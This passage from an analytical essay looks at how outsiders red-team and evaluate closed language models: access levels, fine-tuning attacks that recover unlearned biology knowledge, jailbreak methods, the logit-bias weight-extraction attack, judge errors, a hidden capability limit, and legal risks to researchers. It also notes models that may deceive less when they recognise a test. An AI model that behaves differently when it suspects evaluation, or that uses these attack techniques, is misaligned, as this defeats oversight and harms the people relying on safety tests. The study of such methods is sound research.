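This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a probe can also fail if it is too simple or if the researcher looked in the wrong layer. Casper and colleagues call such methods imperfect. In 2023, one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees was fairly confident that no interpretability work was yet good enough to support confident claims about safety.

Evaluators face a similar problem when a model may have recognized a test. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research raised this concern about the low deception rates it measured in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that deceives less because it has recognized the test might behave worse with real users. Anthropic's staff can search the model's activations for a representation of being tested, suppress it and run the test again. An evaluator without access to the activations has to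 rely on what the model writes, including its written reasoning if the company shows it. Academics can't repeat the staff's experiment, even if the results are published.

Prompt-based tests are also easier to game, because a developer can train a model on known prompts such as those in AdvBench. A successful attack gives the developer little guidance on how to fix the model, whereas white-box methods sometimes let researchers trace a failure to particular components.

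Outside-the-box access gives testers evidence they can't get from prompting or gradients. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used training datasets that found hateful and sexual content and images of child abuse that earlier reviewers had missed. A tester might never have found a prompt that revealed this material.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, treats black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit because it shows how the actual system behaves. An auditor with only the source code and a description of the training data would have to infer that behavior. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* is compatible with this position, since it explains why an auditor may need more than the minimum.

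### Tests that alter the model

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested part of this argument in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Their experiments examined whether attacks that change a model's weights or activations bring out more hidden knowledge than attacks that change only the input.

They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight Meta model with about eight billion parameters. Using eight methods of unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, they tried to make it forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. They saved eight versions from each method and added one that other researchers had released, for a total of 65 models. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores about 25 percent. The original model scored 70 percent.

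They then ran eleven attacks on every model. Five changed only the input, and six altered the model by perturbing activations, deleting weights or fine-tuning. Two of the input attacks used gradients, so the attacks that altered the model had a stronger baseline to beat than ordinary prompting.

The most successful unlearning method lowered the score to 26 percent while leaving the model's other abilities largely intact. The best input attack raised it only to 28 percent, so a tester who stopped there would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone. But the best altering attack raised it to 66 percent. Another method lowered the score to 24 percent, and the best input and altering attacks raised it to 38 and 71 percent, respectively. Only one method held up well, with a score of 36 percent after the strongest attack, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble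 writing fluently.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied its own input attack, which co-authors from outside the institute couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

The fine-tuning took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. With six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. The attack very probably recovered knowledge that was still in the weights rather than teaching the model new facts. Although the examples included biology papers, one step on 64 passages is far too little to teach a model that much biology.

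Che and colleagues also tested whether attacks that alter a model could help predict how well it would withstand input attacks that the tester hadn't tried. When they predicted each model's worst result from four earlier attacks, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.77 if all four were input attacks and 0.83 if some altered the model, a modest gain. In a second experiment, on nine versions of the same Llama model with different refusal or helpfulness training, fine-tuning again tended to beat input attacks. Nine models were too few to show whether success with one kind of attack reliably correlated with success with the other.

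The meaning of the 66 percent figure depends on how the company releases the model. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so the figure directly estimates what a determined user could recover. Che and colleagues note that Meta's red teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release reportedly included no attacks of this kind. Customers of a closed model without a fine-tuning service can't carry out the attack, and the figure overstates what they could get from the model with known prompts. Che and colleagues defend using the figure as a safety margin, comparing it to designing buildings for loads several times greater than they should ever carry. It is unclear how large a margin is reasonable for a language model, and all the evidence comes from descendants of one fairly small model.

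Most of the researchers worked at universities, and the Center for AI Safety provided the computing power. They could run the experiment because Meta had released Llama's weights. To repeat it on a closed model, they would have needed its developer's permission and help.

### Three levels for outside evaluators

"Black-box" and "white-box" describe only what an evaluator can do with the model. Charnock and colleagues add separate scales for how much the company tells the evaluator and how long the evaluation lasts, and combine all three into access levels. They intend the levels for dangerous capability evaluations and match them to the wording of a European code of practice.

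| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, the model's written reasoning and the ability to turn classifiers off | Minimal, such as the company's hidden instructions and the topics it excluded from training data | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Gray-box: adds log-probabilities, control over how the system picks tokens, fine-tuning on any data and the classifiers' responses | Substantial, such as a detailed description of the company's own test methods | At least 20 business days |
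| AL3 | White-box: adds all activations and gradients, fine-tuning with any loss function and full access to the classifiers | Comprehensive, such as a detailed breakdown of the datasets and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

The information scale covers four subjects: training data, deployment, internal tests and safety measures. A company can disclose minimal, substantial or comprehensive information about each. For example, it might share complete records of its internal tests but almost nothing about its training data.

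The time evaluators get with a model ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues write that in one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious faults, but usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong.

More of one kind of access can partly make up for a shortage of another. For example, log-probabilities save time by reducing the number of samples an evaluator needs. But even with the full dataset and the developer's specification for the model, an evaluator who can only prompt the model will find it very hard to detect a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior planted in training and set off by a trigger such as an odd phrase. More documents can also be useless to a team that has no time to read them.

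AL1 is the lowest level, but it gives an evaluator far more access than a university researcher can buy. With the helpful-only version and the classifiers off, the evaluator can find out whether a model that refuses a request is able to answer it, which a doctoral student with an ordinary account can't. Both have black-box access in the technical sense, so a study that reports only "black-box access" omits much of what a reader needs to judge it.

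When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators hadn't tried white-box access on any closed model. They thought companies could provide AL2 but considered AL3 still experimental. METR's later arrangement with Anthropic gave more access than most, but it excluded the model's architecture and so wasn't full white-box access.

### What simple prompting can settle

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents eight lessons from the more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out on over 100 products by October 2024. One is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". In the team's experience, basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better.

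In one test, a model that accepts both images and text usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the same kind of request appeared as words laid over a picture. A separate study looked at 100 web pages that may have been designed to fool a phishing detector, and found that the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo.

Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the success of simple methods partly to how companies build products. The model is usually one component among filters, databases and other software, and an attacker can combine weaknesses in several of them. In another operation, the team used handwritten prompts to discover an application's internal functions and then got the application to run code that extracted private user data. A gradient through the model alone would have revealed nothing about the rest of the application.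 Bullwinkel and colleagues also observe that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than strings from gradient-guided search, so a team that wants to imitate real attackers should start with the handwritten ones.

This is good evidence about whether an ordinary attacker can break a product, because the team tested many real systems, some of them its own company's, and had little reason to prefer simple methods if they kept failing. Prompting also suits many questions about how a product treats people. To look for gender bias, the team asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss, without stating anyone's gender, and labeled the people in 50 images per prompt by hand. It also held long conversations with chatbots while playing a user in distress.

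The evidence is weaker as a general comparison of methods, because Bullwinkel and colleagues report no success rates for simple and gradient-based attacks on the same systems. In addition, their team was looking for harmful failures that real people might run into, and one working attack is enough for that purpose.

An evaluator who has to decide whether a model lacks a dangerous ability can't stop at one working attack, and may not find any. In Che and colleagues' experiment, the best input attack on the most thoroughly unlearned model gained two percentage points, but fine-tuning showed that most of the knowledge was still there. Simple prompting also can't establish why a model failed. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that after a prompt draws out a harmful reply, testers have little insight into the cause and may not know how likely similar prompts are to do the same. They leave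 open how red teams should probe for dangerous capabilities such as deception and self-replication.

Their lesson also depends on how well companies defend their products. They say attackers preferred simple methods because most models were easy to jailbreak at the time. If stronger classifiers block simple attacks, a tester with only a text interface won't know whether the underlying model has become safer.

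## Testing through a commercial API

When an academic tests a closed model through an API, the company controls everything between the prompt and the reply, including the filters, the hidden instructions and the version of the model, and may change any of it without notice. Even after a careful experiment, the tester may not know which combination of these produced the result.

### Two safeguards, one success rate

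Suppose a tester sends 1,000 attacks to a system with an input filter. The filter stops 90 percent of them, and the model refuses 90 percent of the 100 that get through, so ten attacks succeed. Another company has a filter that stops 99 percent of attacks and a model that never refuses. Ten out of 1,000 succeed there too. If *f* is the share that the filter stops and *r* is the share of the rest that the model refuses, then

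attack success rate = (1 − *f*) × (1 − *r*)

The tester can measure the left side, but many pairs of *f* and *r* give the same 1 percent.

| System | Filter stops | Model refuses, of the rest | Success rate with the filter | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 90% | 90% | 1% | 10% |
| Second company | 99% | 0% | 1% | 100% |

The difference matters once an attacker finds a way past the filter, for example by writing in a cipher that the model can read but the filter can't. The attacker then succeeds one time in ten against the first model and every time against the second. The one-in-ten figure assumes that the first model would refuse the attacks the filter blocked as often as it refused those that reached it. It may well refuse the blocked attacks more often, because blatant requests are easy for both the filter and the model to recognize.

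A company can reduce the ambiguity by labeling its refusals, as Anthropic does for Claude Fable 5. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), an API request that triggers one of the new classifiers returns a reason for the refusal and a category. A tester can count these labels to estimate *f*, but can't find out how the model would have answered the blocked requests. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead, and the user sees a notice of the switch. A tester who copied the answers without the notices would attribute Opus 4.8's behavior to Fable 5.

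Anthropic's staff can test the layers separately because they also have Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. On tests of skills such as writing software exploits, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers routed the work to that model. A customer who ran those tests on Fable 5 would have greatly underestimated what its weights could do. Some outside evaluators, unlike customers with ordinary accounts, get versions without safeguards.

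The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested two families of attack and reports overall success rates of 2.72 percent for Fable 5, 5.76 percent for Opus 4.8 and 8.19 percent for the newer Fable 5.1. Attacks from one family, which use a single persuasive message, worked 0.42 percent of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63 percent on Fable 5.1. The rates alone don't show whether the newer model refuses less often or its classifiers let more through.

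### Models that change or disappear

A company can change a system by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them, and that at the peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The bugs may have affected the results of academics who tested Sonnet 4 in those weeks.

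In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues measured how often such changes happen by monitoring 189 endpoints, the addresses at which customers reach particular models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" and asked for one token of output with its log-probabilities. These numbers fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compared average readings from two periods and checked how often randomly reshuffling the readings between the periods would produce as large a difference.

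In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It found nine likely changes across 14 live endpoints at Fireworks, a company that hosts models, and two across four at Microsoft's Azure. The readings aren't enough to tell whether the provider installed a new version, a compressed copy or different chips.

Log-probabilities are often unavailable, so the 2026 method uses only text. It sets the model's randomness to the minimum, which normally makes the model choose the same first token every time. It then looks for inputs on which two tokens are almost tied. On these inputs the first token varies between tries, and a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. Academics could run this check before and after an experiment and at least report that the model seemed to stay the same.

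The damage to replication is easier to see in software engineering than in red teaming. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two 2024 conferences. Of the 69 that used OpenAI models, 18 seemed to come with complete code and data, and the team could run only five of these. They repeated the five experiments, most of them 30 times, partly reproducing two and failing to reproduce the other three.

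In one of the failures, the original researchers had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9 percent of a set of Python programs into other programming languages, but in the repeat runs the figure was between about 46 and 55 percent. The researchers did not state which version of GPT-4 they had used, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from a change of model.

Retired models prevented or limited replication in at least four of the 18 cases. Missing or incomplete code and data, which were the researchers' responsibility, did so more often. The findings of Angermeir and colleagues therefore only moderately support the complaint about companies, though retirement was the only obstacle they found that was specific to commercial models.

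Commercial services also withdraw open-weight models. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight of them through one service, which withdrew four within ten weeks. But anyone who has saved a copy of an open-weight model can still run it elsewhere, which outsiders cannot do with a closed model after the company retires it.

Companies also learn from red teamers' attacks. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days and said at the launch that it uses this traffic to defend against new jailbreaks. It could block an attack before the tester has finished repeating it. That is good for the public, but a reader who later finds that the attack doesn't work can't tell whether the company fixed the fault or the original result was wrong.

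Even without a targeted repair, success rates go out of date. *JailMeter* (2026) rescored 11 attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found generally lower rates on newer models, though Fable 5.1's 8.19 percent is an exception. Researchers can often rebuild the attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) automatically turned papers into working code and matched the published rates in representative settings, but *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) could not reproduce some published rates. Replication also requires access to the same target, which only the company can provide for a closed model.

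Frequent changes to the system also make precise testing expensive, because each result applies to only one version. At Fable 5's launch prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the test with three million questions would cost $90,000.

### Why companies withhold numbers and reasoning

Companies restrict log-probabilities partly because outsiders have used them to recover confidential details of models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues worked out the last layer of weights in some closed models through their APIs. That layer multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed table of weights to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary.

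If the list has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each prompt yields 100,000 scores, but every set of scores is a combination of the same 4,096 columns of the table. If an attacker collects the scores for 5,000 prompts, only 4,096 of the 5,000 sets will be independent. That count is the width of the model, and with further algebra the attacker can recover the table itself, apart from a change of coordinates.

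The APIs showed only the few most likely tokens for each prompt. Carlini and colleagues got around this with a feature called logit bias, which let customers raise any token's score so that the API would show it. After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make it harder.

A red teamer could use the same trick to track the probability that a reply begins with "Sure". Without it, they may miss early progress, because "Sure" may still be too unlikely to appear among the tokens the API shows.

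Since then, access to log-probabilities has shrunk in some ways and grown in others. Late in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned log-probabilities for between five and 20 tokens. These endpoints served all the xAI models on offer and several from OpenAI, such as the GPT-4.1 series. Two years earlier, OpenAI's limit was five tokens. But researchers who need log-probabilities can still use only the minority of endpoints that return them.

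Companies also worry that competitors could use a model's written reasoning to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Red teamers value this reasoning because it may show that the model suspected a test or worked out a harmful answer before refusing. Anthropic says its safeguards block distillation attacks, including attempts to extract even the summarized thinking of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A tester who presses the model to explain a refusal may look much like a competitor collecting training data.

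Fine-tuning services pose a more direct risk because a customer could use one to train away a model's refusals. A company can screen the examples customers upload, or keep its best models out of the service, as OpenAI did in August 2023. Either choice also limits researchers who want to repeat Che and colleagues' experiments on a closed model.

### Company models as judges

When researchers use a company's model to judge the replies they collect, they also adopt some of that company's ideas about harm, because the company trained the model on what to refuse. A model trained to avoid frank answers about drug doses may count such an answer as a successful attack, though a nurse might consider it good advice. It may also mark as safe a friendly reply that makes a lonely teenager more dependent on the chatbot. Detailed scoring instructions help, but the model still has to interpret them.

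The prompts also reflect company definitions of harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compared four widely used red teaming datasets and found that one, HH-RLHF, follows Anthropic's framework of helpfulness and harmlessness. AdvBench treats harm as a violation of a model's alignment or safety constraints. If a researcher attacks a company's model with AdvBench and uses a model from the same company to score the answers, the researcher is largely testing whether the model follows that company's rules.

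Academics can avoid some of this by using HarmBench, another of the four datasets, which draws partly on academic definitions of harm. Faults that the judge shares with the model under test are harder to avoid. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models assigned more negative stereotypes to speakers of African-American English than to those of Standard American English. A judge with the same prejudice could easily miss it in another model's answers.

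Judges also disagree by enough to reverse a paper's conclusion. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored the results with three procedures. Attacks written in languages with little training data succeeded 96.0 percent of the time according to keyword matching, but 2.7 percent of the time according to the Qwen3 model, which judged the replies using a published set of scoring instructions. Keyword matching typically looks for stock refusal phrases, which a refusal or a garbled reply in another language may not contain.

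In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each harmful request without a jailbreak and sampled 100 responses. The success rate was 100 percent when measured by keyword matching and 50 percent when judged by Qwen3. An attack with an apparent success rate of 50 percent after 100 tries may therefore be no more effective than repeating the original request.

A judge with a low error rate can still distort a low success rate. If the true rate is 1 percent, and the judge recognizes 90 percent of harmful replies but wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones, the measured rate is

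0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.88%

Nearly 70 percent of the apparent successes are false alarms. With a judge that wrongly flags only 0.5 percent of harmless replies, the measured success rate falls to about 1.4 percent, even though the tested model is the same.

Nguyen and colleagues' results come from open-weight models, so researchers who avoid APIs have this problem too. But they can keep a copy of an open-weight judge and apply it to next year's models. If the judge is behind an API, its maker can change or retire it, and old and new scores are no longer comparable.

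### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it limited the model's help with building advanced language models and did not tell the people affected. The restriction covered subjects such as training systems for large models and AI chip design. Anthropic described it in the 319-page system card but did not include it in the launch announcement's list of new safeguards.

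*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's original passage. For cybersecurity, biology and suspected distillation, Fable 5 would visibly redirect the request to another model. For frontier AI development, Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively.

The company named three possible methods: rewriting the user's prompt, adding a "steering vector" to the model's activations to push its behavior in a chosen direction, or using a version with a small number of fine-tuned weights. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

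Objections to the covert restriction began within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it appalling, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's.

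Anthropic said it imposed the limit because it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it said it hid the limit because users can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. It added that a hidden safeguard can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepted this reasoning, since every visible refusal helps an attacker map the classifier, but thought the loss of trust was much worse.

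Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10, two days before it suspended Fable 5 to comply with a US government order, which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes. It apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and kept the restriction, but said that flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8 or, on the API, return a reason for the refusal. Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, wrote that the secrecy had lost more of his trust than an open restriction would have, and that he could now test whether Fable was restricted in his own work.

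The share of all traffic affected by a hidden limit like this is a poor guide to how much the limit could distort research. If the affected organizations had made up exactly 0.1 percent of all organizations and sent an average amount of traffic, 0.03 percent of all traffic would have been 30 percent of theirs. They may well have sent more than average, which would lower the 30 percent figure. But an academic measuring how well Fable 5 does AI research might have sent almost only requests that the classifier was designed to detect.

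Say such a test had 100 equally difficult tasks, and Fable 5 could solve 60 percent of them at full strength. If the hidden limit applied to half the tasks and cut the success rate on those to 30 percent, the tester would have measured

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%

A weaker model with no hidden limit could get the same score. If the limit is visible, the tester can exclude the 50 tasks it affected and find that the model scores 60 percent on the rest. A tester who can't see the limit has only the overall score, which isn't enough to work out the model's real ability, the share of tasks affected or the size of the reduction.

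A hidden limit also interferes with tests for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. If Fable 5 did well on ordinary programming and badly on code for training language models, a researcher might suspect the model of sandbagging when the company had in fact limited its performance. The monitoring methods described earlier may not help, because a limit that applies only to flagged requests doesn't change the response to the letter "x".

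Anthropic expected the limits to have minimal effect on anything else the model did, according to the fuller passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Outsiders couldn't check this because they couldn't identify the affected answers. They knew about the limits only because Anthropic had disclosed them.

### The case for testing the interface

A company that wants to know how safe its product is benefits from testing through the API, because most attackers are also customers and have to get past both the filter and the model. In the two-layer example, 1 percent is the right attack success rate for both companies, regardless of which layer stopped the other 99 percent. Testing the bare model with the same prompts would make the second company's product look a hundred times more dangerous than it is.

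Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Anthropic's tests of how safely its models carry out tasks with software tools. Anthropic ran them only on Mythos 5, so that safeguards wouldn't obscure the model's own behavior. Mowshowitz calls this a methodological mistake because the public uses Fable 5 with its safeguards on, and he wants to know what happens under those conditions.

The deployed product can also be much harder to attack than a test of the model would suggest. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, some disguised with one of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 complied with none of them.

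Academics who test the interface are therefore measuring a real risk, and often the one that matters most to the public. But they need to imitate an attacker's persistence as well as their access. If each independent try has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 tries has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, unless the company closes the account first. Anthropic's graph shows that its classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on cyberattack tasks, but nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those tests.

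The result is also weak evidence about people who don't have to use the public interface. Vetted partners can use the same weights as Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. In the system card, Anthropic acknowledges that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. A filter on the API would not restrict someone running a stolen copy.

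## Terms of service, account bans and legal risk

An academic who tests a model through an API also needs the company to keep the account open. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 red teaming practitioners, including a doctoral student in the United States who said that OpenAI had banned the student's laboratory from its API. The laboratory was generating and evaluating harmful content for a red teaming study, and OpenAI had flagged the account for violating its terms.

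This is one person's account, without a date or a reply from OpenAI, so it is unclear what the laboratory had sent or whether it appealed. One case in 22 also doesn't show how common bans are. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues looked for people behind public red teaming datasets and projects, and invited those with the most downloads and citations first. A researcher whose project ended with a ban would have had less to publish and would probably not have been invited.

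### Why red teaming breaks the rules

A company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models, and its terms of service make that list part of a contract. If a customer breaks the policy, the company can close the account or sue. These policies generally prohibit many legal activities. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other companies prohibited many of the methods used in published safety research, including jailbreaks.

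Red teamers can hardly avoid breaking such rules. A study that sends the 500 AdvBench prompts to a chatbot makes 500 requests that the company doesn't want its model to fulfill, and each attack succeeds only if the model complies. Monitoring software receives the same text whether the sender is a student or a criminal. The student may look more suspicious, because a benchmark covers bombs, fraud and hacking within an hour, while a criminal who wants one recipe sends a few related requests. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it said that it used human reviewers and automated systems to find misuse, and that violations could lead to warnings, suspensions and bans.

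A ban can also stop work unrelated to red teaming, since members of a laboratory may use the same API to label data or judge answers. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' identities, which makes the cases hard to check.

The paper describes a case involving Midjourney, a company that sells an image generator. Reid Southen, an artist and a co-author of the paper, had investigated with Gary Marcus whether the generator plagiarized existing images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. In its terms, Midjourney also warned that if users deliberately infringed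 copyright and this cost the company money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You".

But Longpre and colleagues also write that OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely, and researchers have published many attacks on its models. An academic planning a study in 2024 therefore faced a fairly small risk, but could not easily predict what would trigger a ban.

### What seven companies promised in early 2024

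A safe harbor is a company's promise not to ban or sue researchers who test its system in good faith and follow set rules. Longpre and colleagues checked whether seven AI companies offered one and how each handled violations.

| Company | Protection for researchers | Explained how it enforced its policy | Gave reasons for enforcement | Allowed appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
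| Google | None | No | In part | No |
| Anthropic | Security research, at the company's sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws in Llama 2, at the company's sole discretion | No | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | In part | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No formal safe harbor, but permission for adversarial testing if the tester reported harmful outputs immediately | No | No | No |

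A safe harbor limited to security research protects someone who finds a way into other people's accounts, but not someone who gets a chatbot to produce hate speech. The words "sole discretion" weaken it further, because they let a company decide whether a researcher who embarrassed it acted in good faith. Outside criticism can change these terms. OpenAI added academic safety research to its policy after reading a draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper, though the researchers still found the new wording ambiguous.

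The table describes policies as of early 2024, and companies revise such policies often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic opened another channel by inviting researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anthropic does not promise in the announcement to leave their accounts open or not to sue them, so any such protection would have to come from the program's own rules.

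### How fear of a ban changes research

In law, a "chilling effect" occurs when people give up legitimate activity because they fear punishment. Longpre et al. collected examples in informal discussions with colleagues who test AI systems. Many researchers waited for someone else to go first, then stayed close to what that person had done. Others shared sensitive findings only with a small circle of contacts, so fewer people could reproduce the work or learn about the fault.

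Fear of bans or legal action could also affect what researchers study. Longpre and colleagues warn that researchers might study milder attacks instead of more dangerous ones, or text instead of images and models that operate other software. Even an unenforced rule could have this effect if researchers believe someone might enforce it.

This evidence includes no counts and comes from people who were campaigning for a change in policy. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge another bias, probably in the opposite direction, because they heard from researchers who had gone ahead with safety work but not from those who were too worried to start.

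If fear of bans shapes academic red teaming, it doesn't obviously push researchers toward technical exploits. A researcher who asks a chatbot to assess job applicants who write in different dialects is unlikely to be flagged, and much less likely than one who sends hundreds of jailbreaks. But studying some social questions carries the same risk as jailbreaking. For example, a tester who poses as a suicidal teenager may have to ask for exactly what the policy prohibits.

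### Protection from lawsuits and from bans

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. One was a legal safe harbor, under which the company would promise not to sue over good-faith testing. It would treat such testing as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US law against unauthorized access to computers, and waive any terms of service that interfered with that testing. In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company had listed, stop if they came across private data, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

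A lawsuit seems a more remote threat than a ban. The paper's closest example from generative AI is OpenAI's response to a copyright suit by *The New York Times*. In early 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case and alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to obtain its evidence. In ordinary computer security, an older field, companies have threatened and sued academics.

No company can promise researchers protection from criminal law. In some places, producing certain images is a crime, even to test a safeguard. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbors of their own. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy against charging good-faith security researchers, but its definition of good-faith research concerns security flaws and doesn't clearly cover testing whether a model produces hate speech.

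A legal safe harbor would not have helped the laboratory that lost its API access, because OpenAI closed its account but, as far as the interview shows, took no legal action. Longpre and colleagues proposed a technical safe harbor for such cases. A company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research and would reinstate any it suspended by mistake.

In 2025, Longpre and a larger group published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programs that cover more than security bugs and protect the people who report, and a shared system to pass reports on to everyone affected. The shared system would help because a jailbreak found in one company's model may work on another's, and the tester may have no contact at the other company.

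### The request to the US Copyright Office

Researchers also asked the government for protection. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Software is copyrighted too, and researchers worried that getting past a chatbot's defenses might count as circumvention. Every three years, the Copyright Office considers requests for temporary exemptions. In 2023 it received a petition to exempt research into bias in generative AI, and it later considered an exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems.

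Supporters of an exemption had to explain how a law about technical locks applied to a problem with company rules. In an August 2024 letter, the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) accepted that terms of service are not a technical measure, but argued that a company often responds to a breach by imposing one. For example, a company might block the account of a researcher who jailbreaks its model, and the researcher could then get back in only by evading the block. The two groups also conceded that an exemption would leave companies free to set and enforce their terms as before.

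The Office recommends an exemption only if most of the evidence supports it (final rule, Federal Register, 2024). Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, recommended against this one. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she recognized that trustworthy AI was important but found that the harm came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from Section 1201. She suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to act. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the government on communications policy, had supported an exemption. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted all of Perlmutter's recommendations (U.S. Copyright Office, *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*, 2024).

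Despite the refusal, the Copyright Office clarified that some common techniques do not by themselves violate Section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. These include using jailbreak prompts and opening a new account after losing one because of research. Researchers who use them therefore have less to fear from copyright law, but companies can still close their accounts. The ruling also doesn't affect claims for breach of contract or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

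Perlmutter's reasoning supports the premise that academics who test closed models depend on company permission. In her view, the obstacle was the companies' control of their own services. The government could have removed the obstacle with an exemption only if it had come from Section 1201.

On October 28, 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office grouped the requests in the current round into ten classes, and supporters have until December 7 to submit evidence (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*). The deadline for new petitions passed in August, so unless one of the ten classes covers AI research, researchers will have to wait about three years for the next round. Even a successful request would not solve the problem that Perlmutter identified.

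### The government restricts Claude Fable 5

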